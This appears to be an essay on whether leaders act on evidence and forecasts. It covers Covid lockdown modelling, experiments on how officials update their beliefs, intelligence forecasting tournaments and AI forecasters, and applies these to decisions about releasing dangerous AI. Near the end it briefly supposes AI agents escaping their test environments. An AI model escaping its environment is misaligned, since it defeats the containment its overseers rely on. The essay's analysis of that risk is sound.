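The figure of 510,000 deaths is for a country where people carry on as usual while hospitals overflow. Ferguson and colleagues warned near the start of the report that people would very probably change their behaviour without being ordered to. The model didn't include such changes, so the difference between 510,000 and the actual death toll doesn't measure how many lives the lockdown saved.

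They also set aside the economic and ethical consequences of both strategies, including whether the benefits justified months of closed schools and businesses. When they called suppression the only viable option, they meant that it was the only one they had tested that would keep demand within hospital capacity. They didn't include large-scale testing and contact tracing among the policies they compared. In an article carried by allAfrica, a witness to the Inquiry complains that he heard surprisingly little about how Britain could have tackled Covid without lockdowns, even with years to reflect on it. An influential forecast can narrow a debate in this way because it provides numbers only for the options it models.

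The assumed speed of the epidemic was another weakness. Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak*, reports that the government's forecasts originally used a doubling time of five days. Ferguson told him on 17 March that the new baseline was 4.3 days. Ferguson says that Report 9 explored a range that included the true value. Faster growth would have strengthened the argument against mitigation, so the error didn't undermine the main conclusion. But it made the deadline look further away than it was, and the deadline was more useful than the conclusion to a minister who already accepted the conclusion.

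Imperial later released the code as Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon's *CovidSim Report 9*. The code has a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which outsiders rerun a paper's software to check whether they get the same results. The certificate shows that others could reproduce the tables, which some had doubted, but it doesn't resolve the objections to the model's assumptions.

### The week before the order

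Between 16 and 23 March the government relied mostly on voluntary restraint, though it also closed schools to most pupils and then ordered pubs and restaurants to shut. The voluntary measures might have been enough, which gave ministers a reason to hesitate before ordering everyone to stay at home. The *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), from 23 March, record significant uncertainty about how the measures had affected cases, and doubt that enough people were keeping their distance.

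But waiting for more data couldn't have settled the question in time for the government to use the answer. A paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry document also quotes warned that reliable data on the existing measures would take two to three weeks to arrive, by which time hospitals were likely to be under significant pressure.

Delaying a lockdown in the hope of avoiding it can also make it longer. Suppose infections double every four days without a lockdown and halve every 14 days under one, and the government wants to bring them down to a given level before it reopens. Waiting a week adds 1.75 doublings, and each takes 14 days to undo, so the lockdown would last about three and a half weeks longer. Ministers could not tell whether voluntary measures had already slowed or stopped the growth. If they had slowed it, the delay would add less time, and if they had stopped it, a lockdown might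 be unnecessary.

### Warnings that did not reach ministers or did not move them

Wrong estimates explain much of the delay in mid-March, but not the lack of preparation in February. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling subgroup, told the Inquiry that scientists already feared in February that the epidemic would swamp the National Health Service (NHS). Asked why SAGE's minutes didn't record this fear, he said the civil servants who wrote them would have "completely understood" the scientists' views (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

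If Medley is right, officials in the room heard the warning, but a minister who relied on the minutes would have missed it. Ministers were also hearing assurances from the health department. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found that these "misleading assurances", and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared, made it harder to see the threat.

Other warnings did reach Downing Street but had too little effect. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that on 12 March, with only 10 reported deaths, people couldn't conceive how quickly exponential growth would make small numbers very large. He didn't think everyone in Downing Street had grasped the urgency. His account is plausible, but blaming the listeners is convenient for an adviser. Advisers could have made the point more concrete by saying when the beds would run out, as Whitty did in a paper six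 days later.

The Inquiry judged that the danger should have been clear by the end of January and called February "a lost month", BBC News' *Lockdown could have been avoided* reports. It also suggested that stronger measures before mid-March might have made a lockdown unnecessary. The Inquiry criticised the scientists too, and The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that one section is headed "Flawed scientific advice". Ministers who followed SAGE's advice exactly would not have locked down in early March, so it is too simple to say that politicians ignored the science.

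The government also had no plan for a lockdown, as Hallett said when she published her report. Even a minister who believed the worst forecast in February would still have had to ask officials to devise a response from scratch. In the ozone case, by contrast, companies had known for years that they could stop production, and some had worked out what it would cost them.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

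The summary of the Inquiry's report said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and from a paper by Knock and colleagues, who modelled what would have happened if the measures had begun a week earlier. The Inquiry subtracted the estimated deaths from the actual deaths to get the 23,000, which implies about 25,000 deaths instead of 48,000.

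The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that this presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation largely agreed about the wording. Its director general wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of 19 February 2026, that "established" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the figure. The Inquiry's secretary accepted this in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, saying it rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

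The economist David Paton goes further in UnHerd (2025) and calls the 48% "simply not credible". He cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. The average is weak evidence about the effect of a week's delay in an epidemic that was doubling every four days. At that rate infections multiply 3.4 times in a week, so by a crude calculation, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 70% of the deaths, well above the Imperial estimate. The study of timing is more relevant, but countries that expected a bad epidemic may have acted earlier, which would hide some of the benefit. Paton's argument is strongest if people's own caution was already bringing infections under control before 23 March, since an earlier order would then have achieved less.

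The Office for Statistics Regulation also found a problem that matters more for judging the decision. Ferguson confirmed that the calculation moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. To prevent the 23,000 deaths, the government would have had to ask people to stay apart on 9 March and order them to stay at home on 16 March. The first request would have come four days after SAGE had found no scientific grounds for leaving containment, and four days before SAGE realised how out of date its data were. The figure therefore mostly measures the deaths that resulted from acting on estimates that were wrong on 9 March, and does not estimate how many Johnson could have prevented by choosing a lockdown over voluntary measures on 16 March.

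## Experiments on whether officials use evidence

Nobody can observe how a better-informed prime minister would have acted in March 2020, but economists can give evidence to some officials and not to others, or follow what governments do with the results of their own trials. These studies use evidence that already exists, so they test the three steps after its production: whether it reaches officials, whether they believe it and whether it changes policy.

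### Demand for research in Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, 764 officials at conferences, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could exchange some of them for the findings of a real study.

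On average, the officials offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered at least one. They offered about 9% more for large studies than for small ones. These officials wanted to know the results, but the tickets had cost them nothing and the researchers had reduced each study to a single number. Finding and reading an academic paper takes much more effort.

The second experiment was a more realistic test of whether officials would give up time to learn about evidence. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research at a large convention, where they could have spent the time meeting other politicians. Only 37.9% came, partly because some invitations went to out-of-date addresses. Most of the mayors therefore didn't get the evidence directly, even though a trusted organisation offered it free.

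### How officials change their minds

In the tablet experiment, most officials saw the result regardless of what they had offered for it, and then gave a new estimate. On average, they put about two-thirds of the weight on their earlier belief and one-third on the study. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a gain of 0.1 would have lowered their estimate to about 0.3.

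Individual responses varied widely. About 28% of people didn't change their estimate, 15% moved away from the finding and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation arose because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, which hid smaller changes.

Officials also gave too little weight to sample size. One American study had 38 times as many participants as another. In a simple model of rational learning, the weight a reader gives a study, relative to their earlier belief, is proportional to its sample size. The officials gave the larger study only about five times the relative weight of the smaller one. They may have trusted the large study too little, the small one too much, or both.

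Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured this error more directly. They surveyed government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, many of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. At the workshops, 162 of the 526 eligible people took part. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw new results, and then assigned them again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the size of the reported effect and its confidence interval, the range that shows how precise the estimate is.

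A rational reader should move from the old estimate towards the new result by a fraction

*k* = *V*/(*V* + *S*),

where *V* is the variance of the reader's earlier belief and *S* is the variance of the study's estimate. Take an official who expects a programme to raise school attendance by 4 points, with a variance of 4, and reads a study that found 8. If the study is precise (*S* = 1), *k* is 0.8 and the new estimate should be 7.2. If it is imprecise (*S* = 16), *k* is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 4.8. Somebody who goes halfway in both cases ends up at 6, and so makes too little of the good study and too much of the poor one.

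Vivalt and Coville call this error variance neglect. They also found that participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. In their setting, the two biases together could make people expect an effect almost 10% larger than a rational reader with the same starting beliefs would. People would also be too sure of their estimate, with a 95% interval 31% too narrow.

Overconfidence of that size matters most for rare outcomes. If the possible results follow a normal distribution, an outcome at least two standard deviations worse than expected has a 2.3% chance. Someone whose interval is 31% too narrow would put the chance at about 0.2%, less than a tenth of the true figure. Nobody has shown that leaders make the same error about catastrophes, but if they do, it could reverse a decision about a dangerous AI system, even though it would hardly affect one about school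 meals.

The evidence for a good-news bias is mixed. Hjort and colleagues found that officials gave good and bad news almost the same weight, and found no tendency to favour results that confirmed earlier beliefs. Participants in both studies gave too little weight to the precision of results. Vivalt and Coville found that people took precision into account better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, but the Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' study saw sample sizes and still underreacted to them.

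Advisers with more expertise might not help much. In Vivalt and Coville's study, government officials knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but expected larger effects and were more certain of them. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they misread new evidence.

### The tax letters

The session at the Brazilian convention was about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described findings like those from Peru, where a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10% and a version saying that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The presenter also showed the mayors an example letter and gave them a printed summary.

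Between 15 and 24 months later, Hjort and colleagues phoned the municipalities and reached somebody in 81% of them. In the control group, whose mayors received no invitation, 31.7% of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised the rate by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The effect of an invitation was smaller because most invited mayors didn't attend. Of every 100 mayors invited, about 38 attended and about four adopted reminders they wouldn't otherwise have used.

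The session may have worked by changing beliefs. When the researchers called, mayors and tax officials in municipalities whose mayors had attended still gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that the mayors only learned that such letters existed, or that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. If so, the mayors were trusting the organisers, and might also have adopted a bad policy if the same people had recommended it.

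### What American cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied governments that had less reason to doubt the evidence because they had helped to produce it. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. The trials tested nudges, small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. On average, the nudges raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

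DellaVigna and colleagues later asked every department whether it had used the new version after the trial. Departments said they had for 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. They adopted 30% of the nudges with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the others, so a nudge's success seemed to make almost no difference to whether it was adopted.

It made far more difference whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of adopted nudges:

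| | Significant benefit | No significant benefit | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| All trials | 10 of 33 | 10 of 40 | 20 of 73 (27%) |

Good evidence seems to have mattered a great deal when a city was already sending the message before the trial, although the numbers are small. Cities nearly always stopped sending new messages after the trial, however well they had worked. The overall figures don't show this difference because most trials tested new messages.

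DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. An existing letter already has a budget and somebody whose job is to send it, so the department only has to change the wording. A new letter goes out again only if somebody decides to make it part of the routine. In the trials of new messages, the departments that didn't adopt the nudge sent nothing, which suggests they hadn't rejected the wording. Paper and postage costs don't explain the gap, which was about as wide for emails and texts.

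Officials also do not seem to have forgotten or disbelieved the results. Staff told the researchers what they remembered of a trial in 15 cases, and they were right in 14. In a separate survey, city officials said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful of seven options. One said that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs. Intelligence agencies have also made little use of forecasting methods that they paid to test.

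Nobody assigned the new and existing messages at random, so departments that already sent letters may simply have been better organised. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, which makes that explanation less likely. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had persuaded more municipalities to use the recommended wording among those that already sent a letter, but a different model fit the data about as well.

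Researchers, government workers and staff of nudge units predicted an overall adoption rate of 32%, close to the actual rate. But they expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages, and the actual difference was 55. People who try to improve leaders' decisions may make a similar mistake by putting too much effort into better evidence and too little into what happens once leaders have it.

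Neither study observed whether policy changes led to better outcomes. Hjort and colleagues couldn't measure tax compliance. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the nudges that cities kept improved results by an average of 0.89 percentage points across all trials, compared with 2.70 if cities had kept every nudge that helped. These estimates assume that the nudges keep working as well as they did in the trials.

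### Evidence prepared by AI

AI tools could make it easier to get evidence to officials. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, a trial registered for 2026 to 2028, will test one such tool in Sri Lanka's economic policymaking. The registration attributes governments' failure to learn from past evaluations to information overload. If that is the main obstacle, an AI system that finds and summarises research could help a lot. But if Sri Lankan ministries are more like the American cities, officials may get better summaries and still have nobody responsible for acting on them.

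Officials would also have to trust the summaries. *GenAI* is an experiment meant to find out how Italian policymakers value AI's involvement in reviews of research, by having them choose between different ways of producing the reviews. More trust would help only if the summaries deserved it, since people can also rely too heavily on AI advice.

### From tax letters to frontier AI

A mayor who sends reminder letters spends little money, meets little opposition and can stop the following year. Delaying a frontier AI system, one of the most capable in existence, could cost its developer a lot of revenue and let a competitor get ahead. Leaders are therefore likely to be less willing to act on evidence of danger than mayors were to act on evidence about letters.

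On the other hand, high-stakes decisions get more attention. City departments mostly neglected their new letters, but the head of an AI company is unlikely to forget about a major release. According to a comparison by DellaVigna and colleagues, the Chinese government extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country, including policies as ambitious as carbon trading. Large policies can evidently have a higher adoption rate than letters. But local politicians made extra efforts during the experiments, which may have made the policies look more effective than they were.

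Officials who pay attention to evidence don't always use it well, either. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has warned that a single estimate of AI's effect on productivity can contribute to decisions to spend billions. Weak evidence may have a lot of influence when it supports what a government already wants to do.

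Opposition almost certainly reduces the effect of evidence on decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before each trial, and tax reminders don't threaten anyone's career. The Brazilian officials who showed no confirmation bias had little to lose if preschool programmes worked badly. DuPont's executives had much more to lose in the 1970s, and they used gaps in the science to argue for delay. In a contested decision, opponents will also produce their own studies, and readers who ignore how precise each study is will give the weak ones too much weight.

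When a release can't be undone, leaders have reason to look harder for evidence beforehand and to act on a lower probability of harm. But their evidence will usually be worse than the evidence on tax letters, which researchers had repeatedly tested on real taxpayers, because nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe. Leaders will have to judge incomplete tests and indirect arguments, and the experiments suggest that people are bad at telling strong evidence from weak. If the good-news bias is real, a reassuring safety test will also influence leaders more than an alarming one.

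An average over hundreds of mayors is a poor guide to what three executives will do, because a small group's decision is harder to predict. Each executive might, for example, have a 28% chance of ignoring a finding, independently of the others. If all three must agree before the company delays a release, there is a 63% chance that at least one ignores the finding and the release goes ahead. If any one of them can stop the release, the chance that all three ignore the finding is only about 2%. Three executives are also easier to brief in person than 881 mayors.

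The effect of inertia depends on what happens if nobody acts. When nobody acted in the American cities, no letter went out. In a company with a fixed launch date and no rule about test results, the model comes out on time. If a named person must review the results and approve the release, the model is delayed. The city trials suggest that evidence has most influence where somebody already has to make a decision, so it may be worth setting up a review routine before the evidence arrives. But an AI company under pressure may have strong reasons to change or ignore the routine, and no city department had such reasons with its letters.

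## Forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters

American intelligence agencies spent the 2010s testing new ways to forecast world events. These often worked better than the agencies' usual methods, but analysts hardly used them. AI systems can now produce forecasts of similar quality in minutes, so leaders no longer have to hire a team of specialists. But neither people nor AI systems have shown that they can judge the probability of rare disasters, such as an AI catastrophe.

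### The tournament after Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after its intelligence agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* links this failure to the 2006 founding of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays for research that might help the agencies. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, IARPA supported five university teams in four forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan, and who would become president of Russia in 2012.

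IARPA used the Brier score, in which lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. One who says 95% scores 0.0025 or 0.90, so the extra confidence improves the score slightly if the event happens and worsens it much more if it doesn't. The scores covered every day a question stayed open, which also rewarded teams for reaching the right answer early.

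The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers et al., 2014) reports that the project's best forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all forecast days. They were 60% more accurate than the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone, and 40% more accurate than the other teams' forecasts. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by about 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added about 35%.

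The most important of these methods pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. Suppose several people have different evidence that an event will happen, and each puts the chance at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all their evidence would be more confident than any of them. One way to correct for this is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%.

The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into separate teams. Their scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had only been lucky.

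In his slides *How much better can we get*, Tetlock asks how valuable it would have been in January 2003 to know that the probability that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was between 60 and 80%, rather than 100%. That depends on how sure President George W. Bush needed to be before invading. The better estimate might have prevented a war if he needed to be 90% sure, but if he would have invaded at 60%, it was worth nothing to him, however much it improved the agencies' Brier score.

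### The disputed comparison with analysts

Nobody has published data that could show that superforecasters beat the CIA. People often repeat this claim as a finding, but it comes from the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, who wrote in November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages.

The closest evidence comes from a study, led by IARPA's Seth Goldstein, that compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market in which analysts with security clearances took part. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the project's spin-off company, Good Judgment, say that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions. But that method used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius's column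 appeared, so he must have relied mostly on other evidence.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), argues that much of the difference came from how the two sides combined their forecasts. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group used its own prediction market, and the volunteers' simple average was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also chosen the winning method after seeing the results, although it replied that several other methods came within 2% of it. A commenter on the review noted that analysts may have been betting on subjects outside their speciality, in which case the market was a poor test of experts.

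The study therefore shows that volunteers without secret information could, with good statistics, produce better forecasts than the agencies' own market, but not that they understood the world better than analysts. The agencies could have applied the same statistics to their own analysts' forecasts.

### What became of the agencies' market

The agencies had launched their market on a classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 for a North Korean nuclear test sells for 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of a test at about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money, and 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts.

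According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the market's forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited them. IARPA's job was research, so it needed another office to take over the market. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it and then handed it back, and funding ran out in 2020. The agencies also passed the Good Judgment Project's training material to analysts, but none of the officials interviewed knew of a finished report that had used forecasts made with the project's polling method.

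Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these programmes and asked what would help such efforts last. Fifteen mentioned bureaucracy. No office was responsible for getting analysts to use the forecasts, and some analysts may have feared a record of their own mistakes. Fourteen mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 12 said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst had thought the market was for "people who were bored" and had no real job. Only two blamed the difficulty of using the tools, and two blamed distrust of the methods.

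These are opinions, mostly from people with some connection to forecasting, so they can't establish the cause. But they fit what happened in the American cities, which tested new letters and then stopped sending them because sending them was nobody's job. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* criticises forecasting's supporters for assuming that policymakers will use accurate forecasts once somebody publishes them. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* says that even organisations in the effective altruism movement, which has championed forecasting, seldom use it for their own decisions.

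Many interviewees thought one senior official could solve most of the problem by asking to see the forecasts, since analysts would then have a reason to supply them. Sixty percent also favoured requiring analysts to cite the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared analysts would treat this as a formality.

One interviewee argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true when the decision-maker would make the same choice at either probability, as some of the officials who restricted the U-2 flights in 1962 should have. But a forecaster who has never spoken to the decision-maker is unlikely to know which probabilities would change the choice.

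### Forecasts that depend on the decision

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives another reason why leaders neglect forecasts. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance doesn't show whether any available action would change that chance. The report recommends asking forecasters conditional questions about how likely the event is under each policy. If the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a power grid is 25% without new inspections and 10% with them, an official has a reason to order inspections. If the chance is 20% either way, the official should spend the money on something else.

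Conditional forecasts have a flaw of their own, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses. Leaders want to know what a policy would cause, but a conditional forecast also reflects the circumstances in which people tend to adopt it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and that a dangerous model causes a serious incident 40% of the time if its developer releases it on schedule, or 20% of the time if the developer delays it for repairs. Safe models cause none. Developers delay 80 of the dangerous models and, out of caution, 90 of the safe ones:

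| | Models | Dangerous models | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 170 | 80 | 16 | 9.4% |
| Released on schedule | 830 | 20 | 8 | 1.0% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would rate an incident as nearly ten times as likely after a delay as without one, even though delaying a dangerous model halves its danger. An executive who always chose the option with the lower forecast risk would therefore never delay a model.

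Forecasters can avoid this mistake by asking what would happen if a model were delayed and what would happen if the same model were released. These conditional forecasts are more useful to leaders but harder to check, because the developer takes only one of the two courses and the forecast for the other is never tested. The British estimate of 23,000 avoidable Covid deaths has the same weakness.

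### How AI systems learned to forecast

In 2022, Zou and colleagues trained the Autocast language models to answer questions from past forecasting tournaments, but the models forecast poorly. The best one answered 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd's final forecast. It searched a news archive for relevant articles and read the top ten before answering. Models of the same family that read no news answered about 60% correctly.

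Current systems also begin by searching for information, but they do far more with it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how likely Americans were to catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. A program directed a general-purpose language model through the research, and the model gave parts of the problem to other copies of itself. Within two minutes, three copies were at work and the system had read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance at 7%. Its explanation was that vaccine makers would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, regulators would have to approve the products in time, and people would have to use them regularly against a mild illness.

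The best systems also combine several models. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some developers have models from different companies investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system specialised paywalled data. Preseen, another start-up, is trying to score pundits on their past predictions so that its system can select which ones to use.

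Developers can improve these systems by giving them only old information and asking them to forecast events that have since happened. People can't practise this way because they can't forget how things turned out. The method is risky as a test, though, because later information can leak into the model's training data or the search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this leakage as its reason for doubting several claims that AI systems have beaten superforecasters. Tests are more convincing when they use questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

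### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI models forecast. Half of each score comes from prediction-market questions and half from questions about data series. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

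In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large in the same direction would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For two xAI entries, the p-values were 0.16 and 0.15. These results can't rule out a small difference in either direction, and the institute says they fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

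In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute compared improving machines with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to resist the claim, but its objection is fair. AI did less well at first in contests with live opponents. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots in tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus trailed professional forecasters by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but it showed no sign of shrinking while the models improved.

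Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most ForecastBench questions resolved so far cover short periods and involve data series, where AI has natural advantages. On the market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and copying it earns a good score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This half of the benchmark may therefore measure how well entrants avoid making the market's forecast worse.

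AI systems have since done well against live opponents. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. On 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer cup, the first time an AI system had won. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, so his caution is more credible because it goes against his interest. The people competed for a share of $5,000, and the best human forecasters may not have bothered to enter. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April but its professionals only by mid-2027.

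The betting results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Unlike ForecastBench entrants, traders can pick just the questions where the price looks wrong, so they could make money even if no system beats the market overall. Journalists also write about the winners and seldom about traders who lost money.

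Superforecasters may still be slightly better or worse than the best machines, but for most users the difference is too small to matter, because the machines are much faster and cheaper. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Mantic already supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation and has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

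Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Leaders would therefore get less reliable answers to conditional questions, which are the ones they most need to ask. The experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

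### Finding the right question

A forecasting system answers the question it is given, but people surprised by a danger have often failed to ask about it. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped in 2021 that AI advisers would raise such questions. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) test a small part of this ability in *CruxBench*. They gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and asked each model for a "crux", a smaller question whose answer would arrive within a month and help settle the larger one. For a question about an American recession, a crux might be whether investment in AI data centres will stop growing.

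They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in bits. If its probability is *p*, the uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. A crux is worth the amount by which its answer can be expected to reduce this uncertainty. Dai and colleagues estimate the average value from how far the market price moves in the day after an answer arrives.

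The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, about as much as moving a forecast from 50% to 57%. Picking a moment at random averaged 0.007 bits, or a move from 50% to 55%. Picking the best moment in hindsight averaged 0.129 bits, or a move from 50% to 71%. Only the top three models were significantly better than random timing.

Small differences in a crux's wording had large effects. One question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved when police arrested two men on 25 October, four days before prosecutors brought charges, so DeepSeek's crux earned almost nothing.

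The newest models may do better, since Dai and colleagues used only models whose training ended before the events in question. Even a high score on CruxBench would show only that a model can find news that moves a market. Leaders need questions whose answers could change a decision, and these may differ from the questions that move a market. CruxBench also starts from questions somebody already thought worth betting on, so it doesn't test whether a model can find a danger nobody has listed.

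### Rare disasters

The Brier score's problem with rare events persists even when neither forecaster rules them out. Suppose a type of event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 3%. A developer that gains 5 units from a safe release and loses 250 from an unsafe one should release a model only if the risk is below about 2%, so the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

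Each time such an event doesn't happen, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.03² − 0.01² = 0.0008. Each time it does happen, the second forecaster's score is better by 0.99² − 0.97² = 0.0392. On average, the second forecaster is worse by

0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004

per question. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.004, ten times as large. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.004/√*n*, and the true difference is twice that when √*n* = 20. It therefore takes about 400 questions to tell the forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

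With few questions, a less accurate forecaster often scores better by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated long-term risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's short-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate on them. If all 38 had been about events with a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who said 3% would have had about a one-in-three chance of outscoring one who correctly said 1%.

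There will never be 400 independent AI catastrophes to score forecasts against. Tournaments could score forecasts of lesser accidents, such as AI agents escaping their test environments, but someone who forecasts those well may still misjudge the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Accidents with a common cause, such as a flaw that many models share, also aren't independent, so 400 of them would provide less evidence of a forecaster's skill than 400 independent ones. The speed of AI forecasters doesn't help, because a system can make 400 forecasts in an afternoon, but nobody can score them until the outcomes are known.

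### Forecasts of AI progress

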